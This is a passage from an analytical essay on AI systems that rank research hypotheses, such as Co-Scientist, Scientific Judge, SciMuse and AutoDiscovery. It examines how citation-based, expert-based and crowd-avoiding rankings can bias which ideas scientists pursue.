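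The team had not yet published this when they put the question to Co-Scientist. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) justifies this design on the grounds that validating an AI's hypothesis can take decades, so a question whose answer is known but unpublished is a rare chance to check one quickly. Within two days, the system produced the same explanation and ranked it first.

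Some coverage unfairly compared those two days with the decade or so that the researchers had needed. The researchers' years included the experiments that showed the answer was right, and without those experiments nobody could have known that the system's first choice was correct.

Critics made a more damaging point, that the material given to the system included a 2023 paper by Penadés's team reporting that this family of elements steals phage tails to spread. At the time, the researchers thought the elements could only take tails from phages infecting the same cell. They later learned that the elements can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. New Scientist, which reported this, suggested that the system may have got the right answer because it missed the apparent limitation that had held the researchers back.

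Penadés accepted part of this. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he said, and the system had put them together. A commenter in an online discussion titled *sparks of original thought* quoted him as saying that the system had also offered four other hypotheses, that all of them made sense, and that his team had never thought of one of them and was now working on it. Another commenter replied that the system had only combined what it was given. A third said this objection applied to the main hypothesis but might not apply to the others, which seems right. Earlier work had laid the groundwork for the main hypothesis, so the unexpected one is better evidence of originality, though it will be much stronger evidence if the experiments confirm it.

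The fibrosis result drew a similar complaint. Steven O'Reilly, a scientist at a British biotech company, told New Scientist that the drugs were already known to act against fibrosis and that the finding was not new. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) was more favorable but described the hypotheses in the published tests as largely straightforward claims that a given drug will work for a given disease.

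Combining published findings is still useful, because biomedical scientists have connected few of the known facts. But the system has a weakness as a guide to the whole research agenda. It will do best where people have already published most of the relevant findings, and it will have few to combine in areas nobody has studied.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) adds that people can mistake a hypothesis that is ready to test for a broader scientific discovery. The same confusion could affect ranking. A judge that rewards testability will tend to prefer an idea that fits an existing experiment, such as testing a drug that a laboratory can order tomorrow, over one that first needs a new instrument.

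Google has since connected Co-Scientist to a semi-automated reactor. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall et al., 2026) reports that the system designed a safer way to make MXenes, a family of very thin layered materials, and that the reactor produced a layered material with important structural similarities to them. As such links improve, fewer people will be involved between the ranking of a hypothesis and its test.

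### The user's goal and Google's defaults

Google's position is that the scientist stays in charge. Google DeepMind calls the system a partner and says users are responsible for the decisions they make with it. This position has considerable merit. The user writes the goal, can add papers and preferences, and can ignore the report. Two laboratories with different goals will get different shortlists. At Imperial, the team took up an idea as new work that the system hadn't ranked first.

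Problems arise when many laboratories have similar goals and keep the default settings. Suppose 100 laboratories must choose between hypotheses A and B from the earlier example, and each can test only one. Suppose also that their directors, choosing for themselves, give novelty weights spread evenly between 0 and 1. A wins when that weight is above 5/9, so about 44 laboratories test A and 56 test B. If they all adopt a tool that weighs novelty and feasibility equally, B wins by half a point in every laboratory, and all 100 test it. No one then works on an idea that about 44 laboratories would have tried, even though the setting looked fair.

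The result depends on how many directors override the default. If half of them restored their own weights, about 22 laboratories would still test A, which is probably enough to find out whether it works. The example also exaggerates, because real scientists word their goals differently, the system's output varies between runs, and A would come second on this list, where a curious director might notice it. On a list of thousands, though, a modest penalty for boldness could push an idea down to rank 300, where nobody would see it.

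The Proximity agent makes the ideas within one run more varied, which is good for that user but doesn't solve this problem. If 100 users all receive the same list and start from the top, they will still run the same experiment. Laboratories will run different experiments only if their lists differ or they choose from them differently. Researchers have started to measure how varied AI-suggested ideas are, and to simulate a whole community that shares one adviser, so the question can be studied empirically.

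The number of users matters too. Google offers the system to individuals as a tool called Hypothesis Generation. Kohli and Matias write in *Gemini for Science* that access is opening gradually, and that the drug company Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer's crop science business and the US national laboratories are using Co-Scientist in a private preview. A company with a secret project has good reason to want a shortlist that its rivals don't have, so commercial users may change the defaults more readily than academics.

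Competition between systems could also help. FutureHouse, a non-profit, published a rival called Robin in Nature on the same day, and Robin goes further than Co-Scientist in analysing experimental results. But systems that learn from the same literature may agree too often.

The user seems to have real control when the goal is narrow but fairly little when it is broad. To find out which case applies, a scientist can run the same goal several times, sometimes asking for the boldest ideas and sometimes for the quickest tests. Hypotheses that keep appearing under one instruction and never under the other are there because of the emphasis, and the scientist can then decide whether that emphasis is right.

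## Scientific Judge: ranking by citations

A scientist who uses Co-Scientist has to guess how it weighs a bold idea against a practical one. With Scientific Judge, a language model from 2026, the ranking objective is clear. The better of two papers is the one with more citations. The model's developers wanted to know whether AI can learn scientific taste, which they define as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact. Experienced researchers have this ability, but they are few and each usually knows only a handful of specialties. The developers then used the judge to train Scientific Thinker, a second model that proposes ideas.

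### Learning from pairs of papers

For training data, the developers collected about 2.1 million papers published through 2024, with their citation counts, from arXiv, a free online archive of papers mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science. Raw counts are a poor guide to quality, because older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more than others. So they paired papers from the same narrow subcategory and about the same date, and labelled the one with more citations the winner.

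They kept a pair only if the gap was at least 8 citations and at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 18 and 10 citations qualifies because the gap is 8, or 44% of 18, but a pair with 120 and 100 doesn't because the gap is only 17% of 120. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

The developers started from existing open language models of several sizes, the main one with about 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The model is given the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and predicts which has more citations. It makes eight attempts at each pair, scoring 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes answers like the correct ones more likely. The developers call this reinforcement learning from community feedback because the labels come from many scientists' choices about what to cite.

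### How well it predicts citations

Language models often favor whichever option comes first. The developers therefore tested the judge on each pair in both orders and gave credit only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score 25% on this measure.

On the main test of 1,000 new pairs, the 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.7%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 81.6%. A lead of 1.1 points is about eleven pairs, which could easily be luck. It is still impressive that a fairly small open model does as well. The gains also carried over to papers, fields and measures that played no part in the training:

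| Test of the 30-billion-parameter judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Physics papers, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Biology papers | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Which paper reviewers scored higher at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Which paper got more attention online | 78.1% | 86.3% |

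The judge has learned more than how to recognise famous laboratories or fashionable topics. Its developers tested it on 541 pairs in which the same computer scientist was linked to both papers, and on 245 pairs with closely similar topics. Training still raised accuracy by about 8 to 12 points.

But these tests are easier than choosing a project. In the main test, the winner had at least twice as many citations as the loser and at least 32 more. The conference pairs came from the top and bottom tenths of submissions by score. A committee with a shortlist mostly faces close calls, and the tests include few of those. The 2025 result also reflects early popularity, because the developers took the citation counts in July 2026, when the papers were about 7 to 19 months old. It therefore provides little evidence about long-term impact.

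### A generator rewarded for winning

Scientific Thinker reads a highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up study in the form of a title and abstract. During training it writes eight proposals for each paper, and the judge compares them with each other in pairs. If G is the number of proposals, the reward for proposal i is its win rate:

reward of i = (number of other proposals that i beats) / (G − 1).

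A proposal that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 5/7, or 0.71. Every win for one proposal is a loss for another, so the average reward in a batch is always one half, regardless of the batch's quality. The generator improves by writing more proposals like the ones that beat others in their batch. The judge in this training was a smaller version with 4 billion parameters that scored 77.3% on the main test.

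The developers evaluated the generator on 400 papers from 2025, half from after the training period. For each paper, the trained and untrained generators each proposed an idea, and three large language models voted on which idea would get more citations. The larger trained generator won 81.5% of the comparisons for papers from the training period and 83.0% for later ones. No scientist rated the ideas in this evaluation and no laboratory tested them, which the developers acknowledge as a limitation. To support their use of the panel of models, they report that it picked the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time.

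Much of the improvement didn't depend on the citation data. When the developers trained the same generator with a judge that was not trained on the 720,341 pairs, it still won 73.0% and 70.5% of its contests. If 50% means no improvement, roughly two thirds to three quarters of the gain came from having any language model as a judge, and the citation training added the rest. The trained generator also won 54% of contests on average against the three models on the panel, but it lost to Google's Gemini 3 Pro more often than it won.

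A judge that reads only abstracts could also reward invented results. One of the developers' sample outputs describes a financial AI that adapts to live markets, and its abstract reports fewer errors than existing models, although nobody has built the system. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a separate reward model on each researcher's own ratings. They try to avoid rewarding invented results by rewriting proposals in neutral words and deducting points when a proposal presents expected results as established.

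### Why the long shot loses

The developers define a paper's potential impact as its expected citations, summed over all future years. An expected value is an average, so it gives rare, large successes their full weight. But the judge learns from the winners of pairs, and the winner is often not the paper with the higher average.

Suppose a safe idea has a 90% chance of getting 20 citations and otherwise gets none. A long shot has a 5% chance of getting 400 and otherwise gets none. These are invented numbers, but they fit the developers' rules for keeping a pair. The long shot has the higher average, at 20 citations against 18. If the two succeed or fail independently, a comparison can end in three ways:

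- The long shot succeeds and wins: 5%.
- The safe idea succeeds and the long shot fails: 90% × 95% = 85.5%.
- Neither gets a citation: 10% × 95% = 9.5%.

The training set excludes pairs without a winner. The safe idea wins 85.5 of every 90.5 remaining pairs, or about 94%. Even if a successful long shot received 40,000 citations, raising its average to 2,000, it would still lose about 94% of the time.

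The judge has to pick one paper and earns a point only for a correct choice, so its best policy for such a pair is to pick the safe idea every time. If Scientific Thinker wrote seven safe proposals and one long shot, and the judge could distinguish the long shot from the others, the long shot would get a reward of zero.

The safe idea may suit a single researcher's career, but a whole field can take more risk. On average, twenty safe projects would bring about 360 citations and twenty independent long shots about 400. There is a 36% chance that all the long shots would fail and bring none, so a sensible field would fund some of each. A ranking that always puts the safe idea first makes that mix harder to get.

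Publication bias favors long shots, because the judge is trained on papers and many failed projects never become papers. If no failures were published, the long shot would win every pair, with 400 citations to 20, and the judge would learn to recommend it with nothing in the training data to show that it fails 19 times out of 20. In this example, though, publication bias has to be extreme to reverse the result, because the safe idea still wins most pairs if more than about 5% of failures are published. Real failures vary, and a disappointing long shot often becomes a modest paper, so I expect the judge to be biased against long shots in most cases.

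### Citations as a verdict of the community

The case for citations is better than their reputation suggests. Each citation comes from a scientist who had some use for the paper, and millions of them together reflect far more expertise than any panel could. Citations are public, so anyone can recompute the labels or train a rival judge on a different measure, and no company decides what counts as good. A judge trained on citations also predicts reviewers' scores better than one would expect if citations recorded only fashion. Less reassuringly, it predicts online attention about as well.

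The developers accept that citations are imperfect, since some important papers get few at first. They rely on matching papers by field and date to remove the worst distortions. Matching does correct two of them, because mathematics papers are no longer compared with machine-learning papers, or new papers with old ones.

It doesn't correct for differences within a subcategory. The developers published some of the judge's reasoning, though a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drove its answer. In one pair, the judge picked a technical report on Google's Gemini 2.5 models over a paper on a tool for extracting information from scientific text, partly for the report's "brand power". In another, it preferred a report on a new AI model with strong benchmark results to a paper of formal proofs in what it called a niche area. It correctly predicted which paper had more citations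 both times, but I doubt that a funder would want brand power as a criterion.

In one pair, the judge preferred a paper with a new benchmark and a new method to an overview of YOLOv11, an existing program that recognises objects in images. This counted as a mistake because the overview had more citations, but a reasonable scientist might have made the same choice.

Fame is a harder distortion to remove. The Matthew effect, which helped earlier winners get Dutch grants, also brings citations to people and institutions that already have them. The test on pairs linked to the same scientist shows that the judge can predict citations without differences in fame, but not that it ignores fame when the abstract reveals it.

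Matching also doesn't remove the effect of a topic's growth on citations. Suppose a subcategory has two topics, A and B, with 100 equally good papers on each this year. Next year 20 researchers move from B to A and everyone writes one paper, so there are 120 new papers on A and 80 on B. Each new paper cites 20 of this year's papers on its own topic. This year's papers on A then get 120 × 20 / 100 = 24 citations on average, and those on B get 16. The gap of 8 is a third of 24, so a typical pair with one paper from each topic just qualifies for the training set, with the paper on A as the winner. The judge would learn that A is better even though the only difference is that researchers moved there.

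Finally, matching removes any citation evidence about how to choose between fields. The judge is never trained on a mathematics paper paired with a biology paper, but it will still produce an answer if a funder uses it to compare two such proposals.

### From predicting to recommending

Citation judges grew out of earlier attempts to predict where research would go next. One was Science4Cast, a 2021 competition to forecast which concepts AI researchers would combine. In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) built a network of about 64,000 concepts from 143,000 papers, linking two concepts if they appeared together in a title or abstract. Competitors had to predict which unlinked concepts would gain a link within a few years. Rzhetsky and colleagues had already mapped chemicals in much the same way.

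The usual score for such a task is the AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random pair that later gained a link above a random pair that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The best of the ten methods reached about 0.93. One of the simplest used no machine learning and scored each pair of concepts i and j by

s = k_i + k_j,

where k is the number of links a concept already has. This plain measure of popularity beat some of the trained models, so quite a lot of what AI researchers would do next followed from what was already popular.

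Krenn and colleagues called prediction a first step towards suggesting topics, but noted that a predicted link may not be important and that a predictable combination may not be surprising.

*Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) extends this approach to citations. Gu and Krenn used a database of research papers to build a network of about 38,000 concepts from optics and quantum physics. They trained a neural network on pairs of concepts that nobody had studied together by 2016, to predict which pairs would have many citations three years later. On pairs still unstudied in 2019, its AUC was above 0.9 in most tests.

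That figure overstates how well the model can recognise a good idea. A pair that nobody studies gets no citations, so much of the model's skill may lie in predicting which pairs somebody will study. To check this, Gu and Krenn tested the model only on pairs that scientists later combined, asking it to separate those with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer. The AUC dropped to about 0.7, which is still better than chance.

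They had the model rank all of the roughly 694 million pairs that were still unstudied in early 2023, and its top recommendation was to combine "renewable energy" with "cancer cell". They called this "a very high-risk bet". I suspect the pair ranked first mainly because both concepts are popular. To get more useful suggestions, they propose restricting the list to the interests of particular scientists and looking for unusual pairs with high predicted impact. They also want measures that go beyond citations, including surprise.

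Khosrowi objects to inferring recommendations from predictions. That scientists are likely to study something doesn't mean they should, and he calls this inference a naturalistic fallacy. An idea also isn't worth pursuing merely because nobody would otherwise pursue it. A recommendation therefore needs a separate standard of what is worthwhile. Scientific Judge uses citations as its standard, so the question becomes whether citations are the right one.

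His second point is that an accurate prediction reflects whatever caused the outcome. Whether scientists combine two ideas depends on how well the ideas fit together, but also on which topics have funding, whether the relevant specialists know each other and how visible their work is. If the specialists in two areas never meet, an accurate model will give a low score to combining their ideas, even though that might be the most useful suggestion it could make. The same factors affect citation counts, so a judge that learns to predict them well also learns the effects of funding and social networks.

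### When researchers follow the prediction

The published record omits many of researchers' ideas, and citations filter it again, because other scientists have to notice a paper and find it useful. Khosrowi warns that ideas published in remote journals, or expressed in terms that don't fit the accepted theory, may be beyond what these systems can predict. Alzheimer's research is a plausible example. A judge trained on the field's papers from the 2000s would probably have learned to rank papers on amyloid above papers on viruses. Matching papers by field and date would not have helped, because both kinds came from the same field at the same time.

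The bias in a historical record is fixed, but bias can grow once people act on the rankings. This is performativity, where a prediction can change the outcome it predicts because people act on it. Khosrowi gives the example of an economic model that predicts trouble at a bank, leading customers to withdraw their money and cause the trouble. A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts, as when people respond to a forecast of high infections by staying at home.

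The two topics from the earlier example show how a citation judge could create its own training evidence, even when all the papers are equally good. Suppose the 20 researchers moved from B to A because the judge recommended A. Papers on A now have more citations, so when the developers retrain the judge on the new counts, it learns to rate A higher and recommends it again. If 20 more researchers follow, the next year brings 140 papers on A and 60 on B. The previous year's 120 papers on A then get about 23 citations each, and its 80 papers on B get 15. The gap again passes the filter, so the next judge also learns to rate A higher.

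In this simple model, the loop stops when researchers stop switching topics. If the split stays at 120 and 80, papers on both topics get 20 citations each and the advantage disappears. So the effect of a single push fades, but a judge can keep steering people in the same direction if developers keep retraining it and scientists keep following it. Some scientists would instead avoid the recommended topic, hoping for less competition. I don't know which response would be more common, and Khosrowi also treats this as an open question.

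If the loop did occur, the accuracy tests wouldn't reveal it. Khosrowi calls predictions off-policy when the system could not have influenced the research they concern, and on-policy when people chose that research partly because of the system. The tests of Scientific Judge are in effect off-policy, since the researchers who wrote the papers used in them had no access to its advice. High accuracy on these tests suggests that the judge has learned something about what scientists value. After widespread adoption, the same accuracy could mean that the judge has good taste or only that many people follow its advice. In the example of the two topics, the judge would appear more accurate every year.

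A system that steers research isn't necessarily harmful, and steering may be the reason to build it. Khosrowi divides the possible effects by whether the research is worthwhile and who would have pursued it:

| Effect | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Acceleration | Speeds up research that people would have done anyway |
| Expansion | Leads people to worthwhile research that they would have missed |
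| Misdirection | Leads people to research that isn't worth doing |
| Foreclosure | Draws people away from worthwhile research that they would have done |
| Prevention | Stops people from doing research that isn't worth it |

Citation accuracy doesn't distinguish between these effects. A judge could score well while speeding up popular work and drawing people away from neglected ideas that a field will need in ten years. Foreclosure is especially hard to measure because the papers it prevents are never written.

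He recommends simulating groups of researchers who respond to a system's advice, and running experiments with real users. He also suggests an easier check: change what the system predicts and see how its recommendations change. Scientific Judge's developers could do this by ranking the same thousand proposals with one judge trained on early citations and another trained on citations after ten years, then publishing the proposals whose rank changes the most. Funders could see which proposals' ranks depend on the choice of measure, and discuss those before deciding which to fund.

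## Ranking by expert opinion and ranking away from the crowd

Citations show how scientists used a paper after it was written. A ranking can instead use experts' opinions of untested ideas. It can also look for plausible ideas that few researchers are in a position to think of. These two approaches tend to conflict, because experts mostly like ideas close to their own work.

### Asking thousands of scientists

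Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to rate AI ideas about puzzles from their own papers. They started with 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before journal publication), mostly in biology and medicine. A language model extracted the puzzle behind each paper, and the team dropped any puzzle that revealed the authors' own hypotheses. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses from each puzzle and its background. Each author received five of these and rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue them.

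The invitation went to 112,101 scientists. About 6% took part, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

Scientists preferred ideas they thought were likely to be true. A one-point rise in a hypothesis's rated probability of being true went with a rise of about 0.31 points in willingness to pursue it, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, and rated these as more feasible and more likely to be true but less novel. Senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to pursue the AI's ideas, although they didn't rate them any lower.

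The "no" in the study's title refers partly to hypotheses that predict no effect. The human authors proposed one in about 0.8% of the papers, and every AI model proposed them much less often, so few would reach a ranking.

### How well AI predicts the experts

Systems such as Co-Scientist use a language model to judge ideas, so it matters how closely the model's ratings match those of experts. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same rating instructions they gave scientists. The correlation between a model's ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35, where 1 would be perfect. The models rated nearly every idea as fairly good, while the scientists gave weak ideas low marks.

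The researchers then trained a reward model on pairs of hypotheses to which one scientist had given different ratings. It gives each hypothesis a score, r, and the chance that the scientist prefers A to B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

This is the Elo formula on a different scale, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Training raises the score of the preferred hypothesis relative to the other one, and demands a wider lead when the scientist's ratings were further apart. The researchers then tested how often each method picked the hypothesis that the scientist had rated higher:

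| Method | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for biology, tested on biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Reward model for social science, tested on social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| A leading existing reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, scoring each idea separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| The same OpenAI model, choosing between the two | 61% | 59% | 61% |

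Guessing would score 50%. The OpenAI model does poorly when it scores ideas separately, partly because it often gives both ideas in a pair nearly the same mark. It does much better when it has to choose between them, so the trained models beat direct comparison by about 3 to 8 points, a useful but modest lead. However, models' choices in direct comparisons changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

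Bao and colleagues also point out that their models beat the 61% rate at which independent reviewers agreed on which of two conference submissions was better. The comparison is loose because the reviewers judged whole papers, mostly in other fields, whereas the reward model predicts one scientist's choices and has that scientist's own hypotheses in its prompt. A version trained on all fields together also scored below 61% on feasibility in biology, at 57%.

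A model trained only on novelty ratings predicted feasibility in biology correctly 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Scientists seem, if anything, to find more novel ideas less feasible. Someone therefore still has to decide how much each quality counts in a ranking trained on expert opinion.

### What Max Planck group leaders found interesting

Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, asked the simpler question of whether experts found an idea interesting. Their system, SciMuse, proposes joint projects for two researchers. It draws concepts from each researcher's recent papers, chooses a pair of those concepts using a network built from 58 million papers, and has GPT-4 write the proposal. 110 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society rated 4,451 proposals from 1 to 5. The average was 2.4 and the most common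 rating was 1, but about a quarter of the proposals got a 4 or 5.

The low average doesn't show that AI is worse at this than people. Six of the group leaders also rated ideas that PhD students had written in ten minutes each. They didn't know which ideas came from whom, and they scored the students' ideas about the same as the AI's, though ideas written that quickly are a low standard for comparison.

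Proposals built on concept pairs with high predicted citations averaged 2.35, slightly below the 2.45 for random pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. But pairs containing already highly cited concepts tended to have higher predicted impact and interest the experts less, so a model trained on citations and a panel of group leaders would probably rank the same proposals differently.

Gu and Krenn also tested whether AI could predict the ratings. A language model ranked the proposals in an Elo tournament and placed an interesting one above a less interesting one 67% of the time. A small neural network that saw only features of the concept network did a little worse overall, but the experts found about half of its top five picks interesting, compared with a quarter of all proposals.

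### Whose taste the model learns

These models learn the taste of volunteers. The 110 Max Planck group leaders work in a wealthy research organisation, and 104 of them came from its natural-science institutes. Bao and colleagues' sample is much broader. Their respondents resembled the non-respondents in age, publications, citations and earlier work with AI, but people who answer such a survey may still have different tastes from people who ignore it. The respondents also knew that the hypotheses came from AI.

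Authors are well placed to spot nonsense about their own topic, but they also have the largest stake in one answer to the puzzle, which probably explains some of their preference for familiar ideas. In SciMuse too, interest fell as the proposed collaborator's field got further from the rater's own. Gu and Krenn couldn't tell whether raters disliked distant combinations or just cared less about other people's subjects.

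It is hard to tell how much the experts agreed, because almost every idea in both studies had a single rater. Gu and Krenn sensibly avoided showing a promising idea to several groups, which could have started disputes over who had it first. Agreement elsewhere is low, at 61% among conference reviewers and 58% between two experts comparing the same pair of research reports in a study described below. A model trained on such experts' judgments learns an average of tastes that often conflict.

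Averaging expert ratings penalizes ideas that most experts dislike but a few rate highly. Suppose ten experts rate two ideas from 1 to 9. All ten give the first idea a 5. Eight give the second a 2, and the other two give it a 9. The first idea has the higher average, 5 to 3.4. A reward model trained on the experts' preferences would also score it higher, since eight of the ten prefer it. But if a funder used the same ratings to rank ideas by the share of experts who gave them a 9, the second would win, 20% to 0%.

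With one rater per idea, nobody can identify such cases. The second idea would look excellent if its rater was one of the two enthusiasts and poor otherwise. Including a scientist's own hypotheses in the prompt may help the model adapt to that person, which is useful to someone choosing a project. A funder who wants one ranking for everybody still has to choose whose perspective to include.

### Mapping what scientists are likely to think of

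*Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (Sourati and Evans, 2023) starts from the fact that researchers mostly think of ideas that their experience and colleagues put within reach. A computer that can estimate which ideas are within reach can predict discoveries and also look for good ideas that researchers are unlikely to think of. James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, also worked on the thousands-of-scientists study.

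They built a hypergraph, which is a network where one link can join any number of items. Each paper is a link that joins its authors to the materials and properties it mentions. To find materials that scientists may soon connect with ferroelectricity, a kind of reversible electric polarisation, a program takes random walks through the network:

1. Start at the property.
2. Pick a random paper that mentions it.
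3. Pick a random author or material from that paper.
4. Pick a random paper involving that author or material, and continue in the same way for up to 20 steps.

A step from one author to another stands for a conversation between collaborators, and a step from an author to a material stands for the author's experience with it. The program takes 250,000 walks for each property. Scientists are well placed to connect the property with materials that often turn up near it in these walks.

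Suppose only two papers mention ferroelectricity, one by Ana and one by Ben. A random walk that starts at ferroelectricity and goes through authors reaches each of them half the time. If one of Ana's four papers is about material M and Ben has never studied it, the walk reaches M through Ana with probability 1/2 × 1/4, or 1/8. A material that neither has studied can't be reached in two steps, but a longer walk could reach it through one of their co-authors.

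The method predicts scientists' behavior well. Using papers published before 2001, Sourati and Evans listed 50 candidate materials for each of three energy-related properties, then checked the lists against later papers up to 2018. The lists were about twice as accurate as those from a model that used only the text of abstracts. For Covid-19, 36% to 38% of the drugs on their lists entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% for the text-only model.

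But these are weak definitions of discovery. A drug counted if it entered a trial, whatever the result, and an energy material counted once a paper mentioned it together with the property. So the method mostly predicts what scientists will try.

The model can also predict which scientists will make a discovery. For two of the energy properties, 40% of the 50 authors it ranked highest published a discovery within a year. Sourati and Evans worry that someone could use this as a "scoop-machine" to beat other scientists to their next results, though they expect the problem to shrink if everybody has such tools.

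### Searching for "alien" hypotheses

To avoid the crowd, Sourati and Evans favor materials that are far from the property in the network, measured by the fewest steps through authors that connect the two. Distance alone would select many poor candidates, since most materials that nobody has linked to ferroelectricity aren't ferroelectric. So they add a plausibility score, which is high when the words used around the material in published abstracts resemble those used around the property.

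An adjustable parameter, β, sets the balance between plausibility and distance from the crowd. At −1 the system suggests whatever is closest to the crowd, at 0 it considers only plausibility, and at 1 it considers only distance from the crowd. Sourati and Evans call the suggestions at positive settings "alien". At higher values of β, scientists went on to publish fewer of the suggestions and generally took longer to reach the ones they did publish.

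The publication record can't show whether the unpublished suggestions were good, since scientists may leave an idea alone because it is bad or because nobody was in a position to think of it. Sourati and Evans therefore scored the suggestions using scientific theory. They scored materials that turn heat into electricity by a calculated measure of performance, and drugs by how close they are to the disease in a network of interacting proteins.

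At modest positive values of β, the average alien hypothesis scored higher than the average published discovery in the cases examined. The best range was about 0.2 to 0.3, where suggestions were still plausible but scientists were unlikely to reach them unaided, and scores collapsed as β approached 0.4. This is good evidence that researchers crowd into some areas and neglect promising ones, but weaker evidence that any particular suggestion works. The scores are calculations, available for only 178 of the 404 properties, and a drug can be close to the right proteins and still fail in patients. Because the calculations rely on accepted theory, they would also undervalue an idea that contradicts it.

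### Who sets the parameter

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, apply a similar approach to research on language models. They reduced 16,068 papers to 273 recurring building blocks, such as a training technique or a way of testing a model. One model then scores how coherent a combination of blocks is, and another how unavailable it is, meaning how far it lies from what any group of existing authors is placed to propose. The ranking formula is

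score = (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability,

where both quantities are in standard deviations from the average and β runs from 0 to 1. Three invented ideas show what β does:

| Idea | Coherence | Unavailability | Score at β = 0 | Score at β = 0.5 | Score at β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.5 | −1.0 | **1.5** | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Neglected | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | **0.75** | 0.85 |
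| Outlandish | −2.0 | 2.5 | −2.0 | 0.25 | **1.15** |

The familiar idea ranks first when β is below 1/3, the neglected one when β is between 1/3 and 0.625, and the outlandish one when β is above 0.625. So whoever sets β decides which idea ranks first, without changing the ideas or the data.

Artiles and colleagues chose 0.7, while Sourati and Evans chose 0.2 to 0.3. These values aren't directly comparable because the systems measure distance and plausibility differently, but each team chose by its own criteria. Khosrowi asks by whose standards such systems make recommendations, and here those standards are partly the developers'.

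A system that avoids the crowd also has to define the crowd. Artiles and colleagues count only people who publish language-model papers at major conferences, so the system could rate an idea as alien even if it is routine among statisticians. Developers can at least publish β, and users can change it. But laboratories that all follow the same alien list would form a new crowd, unless the advice is varied, for example by randomising or personalising it.

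Artiles and colleagues also tested their scores against later papers. They rebuilt the system from papers published before 2025, ranked all 1.14 million possible three-block combinations, and counted how many of the 2,424 combinations in 2025 papers were in the top 10,000. About 21 would be there by chance.

| β | 2025 combinations found | Of these, entirely new |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
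| 0.6 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Steering a system somewhat away from the crowd helps it find new combinations, but if it is steered too far, it finds almost nothing that people went on to publish. So few matches could mean either that the system succeeded in avoiding the crowd or that it was proposing nonsense.

Ten raters gave the system's ideas and those of Anthropic's Claude the same average quality score, 4.03, and gave random combinations 3.75. With only ten ideas from each source, that difference means little. The system's clearer benefit is variety. By a standard measure of diversity, its 300 ideas were equivalent to about 225 distinct ones, compared with 57 when Claude answered 300 separate requests. Asking Claude for all 300 in one request raised its figure to 198, which closed most of the gap.

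### Rewarding surprise

Another way to get past familiar ideas is to reward results that contradict expectations. In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) built a system that receives a dataset but no research question. It proposes hypotheses, tests each one by running code on the data, and spends more effort on lines of inquiry that have produced surprises.

It measures surprise by asking a language model several times whether a hypothesis is true, both before and after the model sees the result. If k of n answers are "true" beforehand, the model's estimated belief is (1 + k) / (2 + n). If m of n further answers are "true" afterwards, the belief becomes (1 + k + m) / (2 + 2n). A surprise counts only if the belief crosses one half.

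Suppose the model first answers "true" 8 times out of 10, which gives a belief of 9/12, or 0.75. If it answers "true" only once in 10 tries after the test, its belief drops to 10/22, or 0.45, and the system records a surprise. If it answers "true" three times, its belief drops to 12/22, or 0.55, and the system records no surprise.

People with advanced degrees in science and technical subjects also found 67% of these results surprising. When the researchers had the system pursue whatever the language model called surprising, interesting or useful, the figure was between 11% and 21%. Agarwal and colleagues argue that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search, because even scientists disagree about them. But the system still depends on one language model's expectations, because it rewards whatever surprises that model. A model that knows little about a specialty may be surprised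 by what every specialist knows.

*The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (Ai2, 2026) reports a more basic problem. In work with cancer researchers, AutoDiscovery produced hypotheses that were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense without expert context. Ai2 helped build the system, so it had no reason to invent the problem. A surprising result may reflect a real effect, a data-entry error or an unusual group of patients, and no one can tell which from the surprise score alone. The system became much more useful once the researchers brought in their own knowledge, so the ranking again depended on the expert taste it was designed to do without.

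Expert checking works as long as experts can understand the ideas. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) describes Sourati and Evans's system as a "cultural alien", whose hypotheses are unfamiliar but make sense to scientists. It also describes a hypothetical "cognitive alien", whose predictions no human scientist could understand. A committee could reject a cultural alien's senseless suggestion after reading it, but it would have to judge a cognitive alien's suggestion by the system's score alone until someone funded and ran the experiment.

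## Does AI narrow research? Two large studies

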